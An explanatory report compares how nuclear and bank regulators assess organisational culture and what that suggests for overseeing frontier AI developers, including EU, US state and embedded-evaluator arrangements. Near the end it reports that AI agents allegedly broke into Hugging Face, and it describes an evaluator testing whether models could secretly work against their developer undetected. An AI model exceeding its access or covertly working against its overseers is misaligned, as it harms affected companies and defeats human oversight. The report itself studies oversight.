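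Specialists periodically bring this evidence together for a licensee or site. One of them collects documents such as incident reports, staff surveys and ONR's own inspection records, and sorts passages under 14 headings, from "governance and oversight" to "learning culture". The specialist looks for evidence that contradicts the emerging picture as well as evidence that supports it, then presents the results to the site's other inspectors, who debate them at a meeting lasting half a day or a full day. This debate is the main protection against individual bias, because one person may do the whole analysis. The group can change the plan for future inspections. Its conclusions may also inform how closely ONR decides to watch the site, which it expresses as an attention level of routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced.

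ONR mostly leaves formal assessments of culture to the licensee and judges whether they are good enough. A survey alone is usually not enough, and the licensee should also commission assessors from outside its own culture. ONR suggests that an experienced assessor may need about 16 interviews or eight focus groups, and says that the participants should not all be volunteers. It considers a survey adequate if more than 30% of staff complete it. That is a low bar, because the staff who don't reply may be those who no longer expect anything to change. The interviews can make up for this if the assessors seek those people out.

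### Dounreay again in 2026

ONR looked at leadership and culture at Dounreay again in June 2026, while the site was working to return to routine attention for safety. This was the first inspection there to focus on the leadership and culture criteria that ONR uses to set attention levels. ONR's *Dounreay* (2026) reports that the inspector saw some progress on the site's safety improvement plan and rated the site Green for organizational capability, for leadership and management, and for general health and safety.

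The inspector also found minor shortfalls under Condition 36 and worried about the amount of change at the site. Upcoming retirements might make it difficult for Dounreay to stay safe and secure, so the inspector asked for further assurances about how it was managing the risks, including how it would fill vacant posts. ONR will follow this up in routine meetings. ONR raised this problem earlier than the 1998 auditors, who criticized the loss of experienced workers only after it had weakened the site. ONR's summary of the inspection does not identify the shortfalls, and an outsider cannot tell how serious the risk is.

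In June 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticized signs of a poor workplace culture at Sellafield and questioned the company's use of non-disclosure agreements. A poor culture and non-disclosure agreements could both affect nuclear safety if they make staff less willing to speak, because ONR's inspectors rely heavily on interviews.

### Comparison with the NRC

The two regulators differ most in what they can enforce. A British licensee that cuts staff without assessing the risk has broken a licence condition, even if all its equipment works. The NRC has no such general condition, so it usually has to find some other violation or a performance failing before it can act. The difference is much smaller for attitudes. If the manager from Cedar Bend, the invented American plant, dismissed odd readings at a British site, ONR could not prosecute him for a lack of curiosity either.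 But it could treat his behaviour as evidence of poor decision-making under MS.3, and consider it when planning inspections and setting the site's attention level.

ONR also has more discretion than the NRC. An American company can usually work out from the NRC's published Action Matrix how the NRC will respond to another White finding. ONR publishes its criteria too, but its inspectors must judge what words such as "adequate" and "prudent" require. This discretion let NII act on a pattern of poor work at British Energy that might never have reached a threshold. It also makes it harder for a licensee to predict what ONR will do, or to show that ONR has treated it differently from another company.

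A British licensee can appeal to a tribunal against an improvement notice, which orders it to correct a breach, and an American licensee can ask for a hearing on an NRC order. But ONR does much of its work on culture through advice, meetings and attention levels, which give a licensee less to appeal against. The licensee's main remedy is to persuade the inspector, who may know the site well. This probably settles many disagreements quickly but makes oversight less consistent.

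### Complaints about delay and proportion

A licensee that must do what is "adequate" may not know when it has done enough, so it may write longer justifications than necessary to avoid an argument. ONR has tried to limit this. It allows simpler procedures at low-hazard sites, can release a Category 2 change before the 20 days end, and checks only a sample of the less important changes. A licensee can also satisfy ONR by following the industry's own guide, most recently the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025). ONR belongs to the working group that maintains the guide, which should keep it practical but also means the regulator helps write the standard with the companies it will judge.

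The wider complaint is that British nuclear regulation is slow and expensive. In 2025, the government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to examine the system. In November, the taskforce reported that regulators and companies had become too averse to risk and too concerned with process. Its 47 recommendations included a single commission to make final decisions where several regulators now overlap, and clearer limits on how much a company must spend to reduce risks that are already small. Within days, the government accepted the recommendations in principle and promised an implementation plan within three months.

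Clearer limits should work reasonably well for engineering, where a company can estimate what a thicker wall costs and how much risk it removes. It is much harder to estimate how much risk Saltmarsh adds by losing four reviewers. The cut could therefore pass a strict cost-benefit test, because the savings are certain and the harm may take years to appear. But ONR would struggle to show that every justification written under Condition 36 has been worth the effort, since nobody can count the bad reorganizations that companies abandoned because they had to explain them first.

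## Supervision of behaviour and culture at banks since 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors mostly checked a bank's accounts, risk controls and compliance with rules. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, decided afterwards that this was not enough. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015), a handbook for other supervisors, attributes the crisis partly to the behaviour of directors and managers, more than to the governance structures they worked in.

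DNB began examining behaviour and culture in 2010. Some of its staff wondered whether it was exceeding its remit and doing the work of management consultants. The NRC made a similar objection when it refused to evaluate safety culture routinely. DNB went ahead because it reasoned that its duty to protect financial stability required it to watch anything that might endanger that stability.

Banks are in some ways a closer comparison for AI developers than nuclear power stations are. A reactor runs for decades on much the same design, while a bank can launch a product, buy a competitor or replace its managers within months. Supervisors also deal with large banks all year round, so when they begin to worry about a bank's culture, they already know its managers and have many of its documents.

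### How the Dutch central bank examines a board

DNB hired specialists for this work. *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that it started with four organizational psychologists, two change-management experts and two lawyers. By 2015 the team had completed just over 50 assessments of banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices. After eight years it had 13 experts and had completed 100 assessments, according to FINSIA, an Australasian professional body for finance. That averages 12 or 13 a year, or roughly one per expert.

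DNB chooses which institutions to examine by risk. The concern may come from an analysis of the whole sector or from the supervisors who deal with one institution. In one case, a fine and changes to risk management had made little difference at a medium-sized institution with a history of compliance failures, so its supervisors asked the specialists to find out why.

Suppose Noordkade, an invented bank, bought a smaller lender last year, and its supervisors suspect that the board approves whatever the chief executive proposes. The examiners first read about the bank's business model, governance, pay incentives and staff surveys. They then choose one strategic decision to study, the purchase, because directors find it easier to describe what they did on a particular occasion than their culture. The examiners explain their plan to the management board in person because they think a meeting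 builds more trust than a letter.

Next they read the minutes and other papers on the purchase, and ask each director to complete a self-assessment of qualities such as social skills and willingness to reflect. Directors at real institutions have sometimes sent a CV instead, or replied that they did not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists on an answer.

The examiners rely mainly on interviews with directors, members of the supervisory board (which oversees the management board) and staff. They compare what each person was supposed to do with what they did, and they listen for revealing words. At one institution, directors kept mentioning "respect". The examiners asked each of them what it meant and concluded that the directors were still being polite to one another and holding back criticism.

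The examiners can also survey employees at every level, which the NRC's commissioners forbade their own staff to do. Two examiners attend a board meeting, usually towards the end of the examination. They watch who speaks, for how long, and how the chair treats people who disagree, and pay little attention to the business under discussion.

Each interviewer then sorts the evidence under four headings: decision-making, leadership, communication and group dynamics. The team accepts a pattern only if several methods reveal it. At Noordkade, the minutes record a unanimous vote for the purchase, but two directors say in interviews that they had doubts and kept quiet. Employees report in the survey that managers dislike bad news, and at the meeting the chief executive answers every question himself. Supervisors from outside the team, including some from the Dutch financial markets regulator, challenge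 the findings before and after the team chooses a rating of red, orange or green.

The examiners rate Noordkade orange, which means it has serious risks that have not yet caused major financial problems. They discuss their findings with the board, explain what changes they expect, and monitor what the bank does. They would mostly confirm what works well if the rating were green, and take formal action to force quick changes if it were red.

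DNB also uses red for boards that do not recognize their own risky behaviour, so a board that disputes a finding for good reasons may look like one that can't see its faults.

A consultant pointed out to Conley and colleagues that no Dutch law forbids a dominant chief executive. DNB therefore has to argue that the situation is dangerous and put pressure on the bank. It can evidently be persuasive, since some of its examinations have led to the dismissal of board members.

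### Whether the banks changed

An independent consultancy evaluated DNB's method by asking board members at nine institutions, experts, and others such as the finance ministry for their views. Those consulted considered the examiners professional and the method effective. This shows that the method was well received, but not that it changed how banks behave.

DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) comes closer to answering that question. It reviews examinations of 19 banks since 2015, nine of them from outside the Netherlands. Most had improved how they made decisions, for example by preparing more thoroughly and recording the opinions of risk and compliance staff. But about half still did not involve these staff enough, and half had too high an opinion of their own risk culture, the banking counterpart of safety culture. The EU's AI code of practice also uses the term "risk culture".

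DNB followed two of the banks through several examinations. At first, both tended to rush into solutions and blame their problems on outside causes. Both later worked on how their senior managers behaved as a group. One still acted quickly without understanding the underlying problem, and its staff felt that DNB misunderstood them. The other still gave people little opportunity to discuss how they worked together.

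DNB concludes that banks can change their behaviour and culture. The improvements are encouraging, but DNB was judging its own work and had no comparison group. It had examined most of the banks because it was already worried about them, so some would probably have improved anyway. DNB also admits that it may have reinforced the habit of quick fixes by asking detailed questions and demanding particular measures.

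Conley and colleagues are more cautious. They interviewed 25 people, including DNB staff, executives and advisers, and found a generally positive response to the programme. But they concluded that its tangible effect "remains unproven" and doubted that it would work in larger banking systems with a different business culture.

The bankers disagreed about whether a board can put on an act for its examiners. One had heard from the examiners that a "real macho CEO" could keep up an act for only half an hour. Another, a chief executive, said his board settled its disagreements before the meeting in case the examiners saw them as dysfunction. If many boards do this, the examiners won't see the open disagreement that DNB is looking for.

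Some bankers also complained that DNB concentrates on the top of the organization and misses middle managers, whom one banker considered the most important in changing a bank's culture. Others wanted clearer measures. DNB staff told the researchers that judging culture depends on broad principles. DNB had tried a numerical metric in an early pilot but abandoned it, whereas the NRC chose to count findings.

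### The Commonwealth Bank inquiry

In August 2017, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) announced a public inquiry into governance, culture and accountability at Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest lender. The announcement followed a lawsuit against the bank over repeated breaches of money-laundering laws. APRA's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* names the three panel members: John Laker, chairman of an ethics body called the Banking and Finance Oath; Jillian Broadbent, a company director; and Graeme Samuel, a professor at Monash Business School. They began work in October and finished at the end of April 2018.

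The panel's central finding, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018), was that the bank's continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of its senior managers to other risks. The panel found complacency from the top down, and thought the bank reacted to risks instead of anticipating them and failed to learn from its mistakes. The Mandarin's *Morrison* reports that the panel also criticized the bank for being too collegial, which left less room for constructive criticism. DNB found the opposite problem at many of its 19 banks, where directors felt little connection with one another. A supervisor therefore needs to find out whether a board's members challenge one another before treating their harmony as a good or a bad sign.

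The panel made 35 recommendations, and APRA added A$1 billion (US$753 million) to the bank's minimum capital requirement. The bank kept the money, which it would have lost in a fine, but had to fund more of its business with shareholders' capital, which tends to reduce its returns. *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on* puts the immediate effect at 0.27 percentage points off the bank's main capital ratio, which fell to 9.8%. The addition was to stay until APRA was satisfied that the bank had dealt with the recommendations.

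The bank gave APRA a legally enforceable undertaking to do so, and a consultancy, Promontory, reported on its progress. On 20 November 2020, APRA halved the addition to A$500 million because of that progress, according to Commonwealth Bank (2021). The bank finished the remedial work by 30 September 2021 and then had to show that the changes would last.

APRA had attached a financial cost to poor culture, and could reduce it as the bank improved. The NRC has no such tool for a plant with a poor culture but no violations. However, as at Dounreay, completing the recommendations doesn't prove that attitudes have changed. Like the NRC's culture assessments at Column 4 plants, the inquiry also came too late to give early warning.

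### Retreats in London and Frankfurt

In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial companies treat their customers, planned to examine whether banks' programmes for changing their culture were working. It wanted to look at how banks paid, appraised and promoted middle managers, and how they handled staff concerns (business plan quoted in Hamblin, 2015, *FCA to shround cultural review in secrecy*). Such a review could have filled the gap that some Dutch bankers saw in DNB's work.

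The FCA stopped its review of bank culture after the first phase and told the banks on 18 December. City AM's *Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) under fire* reported the FCA's argument that each lender was unique and hard to compare with others. The FCA also said that the Banking Standards Board was working on similar issues (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA responds to FOIA on decision to cease work on banking culture*, 2016), and it preferred to work with banks individually. Some commentators suspected political interference, which the Treasury denied. The FCA's leaders told a parliamentary committee that "there was nothing secret" about the decision (Uttley, *FCA denies cover-up of cancelled bank culture review*, 2016).

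DNB also warns that its findings at different institutions are only partly comparable, which supports the FCA's point about comparisons. DNB still published the patterns it found, without naming any bank. The FCA dealt with banks one at a time, which made it harder for outsiders to judge whether it was asking enough of them.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has incorporated DNB's method into its own supervision. In July 2024 it published a draft *Guide on governance and risk culture* (ECB (2024)), in which it said that banks had generally not made enough progress and promised closer scrutiny. Two years later it decided to replace the draft with a report "focused exclusively on good practices", planned for early 2027 (ECB (2026)).

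In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (2026), Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, presented the review of the guide as part of a wider effort to simplify the ECB's guidance. He was not an opponent of examining culture, having written the foreword to DNB's handbook in 2015. EU and national laws on governance still apply, and the ECB can still examine a bank's board. But PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) notes that a bank's departure from an ECB guide should not by itself lead to a supervisory reaction. A report on good practices will probably carry even less weight than a guide. The NRC also narrowed its oversight of culture in 2026.

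### Bank supervision as a model for AI developers

Several writers want governments to supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision might be the best way to manage the risks of AI without stifling innovation. He defines supervision as giving government staff the power to gather information and wide discretion in how they respond. His paper *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges that supervisors sometimes have little accountability, but argues that they often use their power effectively.

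Bennett builds on this in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, arguing that periodic inspections and standard reports can't keep up with a complex, fast-moving industry. He proposes that regulators instead have extensive access to information, monitor each company continuously, and assign staff who come to know it well. These staff need not work in the company's offices, although *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests some might. Bennett finds finance more instructive than nuclear power, even though a nuclear accident more obviously resembles an AI catastrophe. He also warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

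An article from May 2026 likewise called bank supervision "the best framework" for the most advanced AI companies. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes the article, objects to creating another bureaucracy of experts. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws a different lesson from banking. It proposes buffers and coordinated responses to reported risks, neither of which requires anyone to judge a company's culture.

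Wills and Bennett argue for supervision in general, and a supervisor with the access they recommend could also examine culture. DNB's method would transfer fairly easily to AI developers. Examiners could pick one model launch, read the documents behind the decision, and ask who had doubts and what happened to those doubts. There are few frontier developers, so a team of DNB's size could probably examine each one every year.

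Examiners' judgements would be harder to check at an AI developer than at a bank. A bank supervisor can compare its judgements with later loan defaults, customer complaints and losses at many institutions. The worst failure at an AI developer might come without a series of smaller losses beforehand. Lesser incidents would give a supervisor some feedback, but nobody knows how closely they are related to the risk of a catastrophe.

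Frequent feedback can mislead, even in banking. Commonwealth Bank's profits were real, but they made its managers less alert to other risks. An AI developer whose revenue is growing quickly could become complacent in the same way, and so could its supervisor. Continuing access also doesn't guarantee that supervisors will act in time. Three supervised banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, failed in 2023. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) notes that these were three of the four largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets, though they did not test DNB's method.

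A regulator of AI developers would also need its own version of APRA's capital addition. Banks must hold a minimum level of capital, which a supervisor can raise or lower in small steps. AI developers have no equivalent requirement, so a regulator that found a poor culture might have to choose between giving advice and stopping a launch.

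## Rules and proposals for outside assessment of culture at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Researchers called for a safety culture in AI before governments wrote rules about it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied the accident researcher Nancy Leveson's lessons to AI, and argued that organizations responsible for AI systems should build a strong safety culture and have the leadership to maintain it. It cited Boeing as a warning, because the company's culture led to irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs even though aviation is known for its safety culture. David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) discussed how hard it would be to build such a culture in a field without standard safety practices.

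Another proposal is an industry body like INPO, an organization of American nuclear companies. It could agree on a list of safety culture traits and send experienced people from one company to review another. These reviewers would know what to look for, but AI developers compete on the research they would need to see, so a developer may not let a rival's staff in. INPO's members also answer to a regulator that can shut down their plants, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary body without losing a licence.

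*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes up the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. It argues that culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one for safety reasons. A law that makes a company open a channel for complaints therefore can't make staff feel entitled to use it. The rules below differ in how far they try to influence culture, whether they let an outsider assess it, and what happens to a company whose culture is poor.

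### The EU code's measure on risk culture

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply, and companies that don't sign it may show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

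In Measure 8.3, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people managing systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The code lists seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risks have enough independence to be unbiased.
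4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
5. Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds.

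The list includes anonymous staff surveys only as an example. Its indicators are joined by "and/or", so a signatory could skip the survey and point to other evidence. The code doesn't specify how often to run a survey, how many staff should reply or what result would be good enough, and signatories can run the survey without outside help.

The survey topics are also narrow. They don't include whether managers would delay a launch for safety reasons, although answers about management's commitment were among the more informative in the 2010 survey of American nuclear workers. The fifth indicator is more useful because it covers what happens to a concern after someone raises it, which was the weak point at Davis-Besse.

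The code is more specific about structure. Under the code, the board should make a committee responsible for overseeing systemic risk. At least one executive should monitor how the company manages that risk, and this person must not also run research or product development. Staff who manage systemic risk should have enough money, people, information and computing power. An outsider could check much of this from an organization chart and a budget, but could not learn the company's values from them.

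#### What the Commission can see and do

A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of approving it. The framework must describe the company's measures for managing risk, which the code's glossary defines to include the governance commitments. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, therefore includes a heading for risk culture in its outline of what a framework should contain. The company must also keep track of its processes and key decisions so that it can prove to the AI Office, if asked, that it is following the code.

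At least once a year, the company itself assesses whether it has kept to its framework and records any lapses and the reasons for them. The code provides for independent outside evaluators to test models, but it does not require anyone from outside to interview staff or watch how they make decisions.

The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, these powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

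Suppose Larkfield, an invented AI developer, has signed the code. In its anonymous survey, 45% of the people who test its models say they would not feel comfortable questioning a launch date. The Commission can ask for the results and for evidence of how the company responded. If managers ignored the survey, the Commission has good reason to doubt that Larkfield is following Measure 8.3.

Penalizing Larkfield would be harder. The code is voluntary, so the Commission would probably have to show that the company had broken the Act itself, for example by failing to reduce a systemic risk. A bad survey result doesn't establish that. It is a better reason to look closely at Larkfield's next risk assessment, and perhaps to ask for access to the model. Using surveys this way could also discourage companies from running them, because a rival that never asked its staff would have no bad results to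 hand over.

The Commission would need people able to judge such evidence. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and for faster hiring and better pay to attract technical talent. That would be a large team for 5 to 15 companies, but the statement doesn't mention anyone with a background in organizational psychology, which the Dutch central bank relied on to examine boards.

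### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as based on the same core template. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on its models and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which may help the state learn about a poor culture from someone who works in it, but the law doesn't provide for inspections of culture. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an annual audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York originally passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which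 industry had heavy influence.

California legislators introduced two further bills about assessors in 2025. SB 813 proposed independent organizations to certify AI models and developers, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. Either bill would make it easier to find out who the assessors are, but would not give them a method for judging a company's culture.

#### What the Illinois audits cover

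In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first American law to require annual third-party audits of frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 and apply to companies with annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the framework and the reports a developer must publish. The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The audit report must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do so.

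The Act does not require the auditor to assess culture. Its closest provisions require the framework to describe "internal governance practices" and the auditor to assess whether senior staff have real authority. An auditor could interpret the second provision broadly and ask, for example, when the head of safety last delayed a launch. But the Act entitles auditors only to materials, not to interviews with staff.

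Suppose Larkfield's framework promises that an executive committee will review any objection from its testers before a launch, and the auditor finds two objections that the committee never saw. The auditor must report this as a deviation, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty because Larkfield has broken its own framework. The following year the testers raise no objections because they have learned that objecting hurts their careers, so Larkfield complies fully even though its culture is worse.

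If a developer includes a section on risk culture in its framework to satisfy the EU, the promises in that section could become auditable in Illinois. An auditor could check, for example, that a promised annual staff survey took place. This also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

The Act's audit covers only Section 10, so the auditor does not have to look at a better source of evidence about culture, the records of employee reports under Section 20. That section requires a large developer to let employees whose jobs involve critical safety incidents report dangers anonymously. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must inform its directors and officers of the reports, except those whom a report accuses. An assessor could follow individual complaints through these records and see whether anyone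 acted on them. Other employees, such as someone in sales who noticed a problem, might have to report it in another way.

The Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered by the audits, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act bans retaliation but does not apply these penalties to it. It also gives employees no right to sue, though they keep their rights under other laws.

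The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, so a critical report may damage it more than a fine would. The company can't make the auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither can have a financial interest in the other.

#### A lawsuit about culture

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. The best known happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

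These are allegations that OpenAI can contest. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and make its managers testify under oath, which none of the three state laws would normally do. A lawsuit can also lead to a serious penalty, but only after something has gone wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, and calls for internal controls and a board committee. OpenAI describes its commitment as accepting independent assessments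 of its "safety controls", which an auditor could assess without examining the company's culture.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closest to letting outsiders judge a developer's culture. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says they may assess safety practices and risk management as well as models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in the largest banks.

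METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, for example of customer data or model architecture, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted information. METR could therefore report, against Anthropic's wishes, that managers had dismissed a worrying test result.

The comparison with banks is generous in one respect, since a bank can't choose its supervisor, as Anthropic could. METR's expertise is in testing models and investigating incidents. Its staff may learn a lot about Anthropic's culture from working there, but they are not doing a structured culture assessment like those of the NRC or the Dutch central bank. METR does seem to want more evidence from people. The day before the announcement, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator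 METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic will fund Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. It is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic under the Illinois Act, because the Act doesn't define a financial interest.

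#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their work concerns models and safeguards. Apollo, for example, will send six people for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company would notice.

The rules on talking to staff make it difficult to learn much about culture. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages.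 OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This rule is a sensible way to avoid publishing rumours about a model, but it would severely limit an assessment of culture. An employee's account of being afraid to speak is often the only evidence of that fear, so the assessor could publish it only if the company confirmed the complaint against itself.

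Employees may already have reason to be careful about what they tell outside assessors. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. He is not a neutral witness, and none of OpenAI's assessors has the NRC's power to investigate such a dispute.

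Time is another limit. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An investigation of one incident can work under those conditions, but an assessor studying how a company usually behaves would need to see much more of its ordinary work.

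### Audit standards and scorecards

Common standards would make it harder for a company to set the terms of its own audit. Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed standards for outside audits of frontier developers in January 2026, months before Illinois passed its law. The Illinois Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so whoever writes those standards could strongly influence whether auditors examine how staff behave or review only documents.

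Outside groups can also compare companies without their permission. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares developers' published governance commitments under several headings, including one for culture that uses Measure 8.3 as the benchmark. It found no public safety framework for three of the companies. However, a company with a poor culture could do well in such a comparison if it had a good policy team.

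The table summarizes how each arrangement treats culture.

| Arrangement | What it asks of the company's culture | What an outsider can assess | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 8.3 | Signatories promote a healthy risk culture | The Commission can request records and any survey results | Fine or recall, if the company has broken the AI Act |
| SB 53 (California) and the RAISE Act (New York) | Nothing directly | Published frameworks and reported incidents | None for poor culture alone |
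| SB 315 (Illinois) | Nothing directly | From 2028, auditors check compliance and internal controls | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the framework or certain other duties |
| White House accord | Internal controls and a board committee | Whatever the company agrees with its auditor | None in law |
| METR at Anthropic | Nothing specific | Safety practices, seen from inside | Critical published report |
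| OpenAI's four assessors | Nothing specific | Mainly models and safeguards | Critical published report |
| Future of Life Institute scorecard | Compares companies with Measure 8.3 | Published commitments | Bad publicity |

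## Evidence a regulator could use to judge an AI developer's safety culture

The outside evaluators now working at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly study models and safeguards. An assessor judging either company's culture would need evidence that is hard to fake, because a company can prepare for whatever it expects an assessor to examine. For example, three years of promotion decisions would be harder to fake than a written policy, which managers can revise in a week.

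The table lists nine kinds of evidence, roughly in order from easiest to hardest to stage. The last column gives the closest traits from the common language that the NRC and the nuclear industry use.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead | Access needed | Nuclear trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements and policies | What leaders have committed themselves to | A good policy team can write them while nothing else changes | None | Effective safety communication |
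| Staff surveys and interviews | Whether staff think safety comes first and feel able to object | Managers choose the questions and timing; staff may be loyal, resentful or afraid | Raw survey answers, and private interviews with staff the assessor picks | Environment for raising concerns; respectful work environment |
| Staffing and computing power for safety | Whether safety teams can do their work | A company can relabel ordinary product work as safety | Budgets, staff lists and logs of computer use | Leadership safety values and actions |
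| Records of concerns raised and closed | Whether anyone investigates problems and fixes them | Staff can close a report without fixing the problem; few reports may mean frightened staff | The reporting system, and the people who used it | Problem identification and resolution |
| Pay and promotion | What managers reward | Each decision has several causes, and the numbers are small | Personnel records for several years | Leadership safety values and actions; personal accountability |
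| Departures and exit agreements | Whether insiders have lost confidence, and whether they may say so | Some leavers have grievances or better offers; agreements keep others quiet | The agreements, and interviews with a sample of leavers | Environment for raising concerns |
| Decisions where safety and a launch date conflicted | What the company gives up for safety | A delay may have had another cause | Test results, decision papers and messages from the time | Decision-making |
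| Incident detection and reporting times | Whether staff notice trouble and pass it on | The company may choose the date from which it counts | Alert logs, and the records of outsiders who were affected | Questioning attitude; problem identification and resolution |
| Repeated failings | Whether the company learns | A company that looks harder finds more | Dates and causes of all known incidents | Continuous learning |

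A company may easily hide evidence that it would struggle to fake. For example, it can't fake a quick response to an incident that outsiders discovered, but it can keep quiet about one that nobody else has noticed. For most of these kinds of evidence, an assessor therefore needs complete records rather than a selection made by the company.

A developer's public statements become more useful as evidence over time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, sets out goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. At publication, such goals are evidence only of what the company wants people to expect, but a year later a regulator can compare them with what it did.

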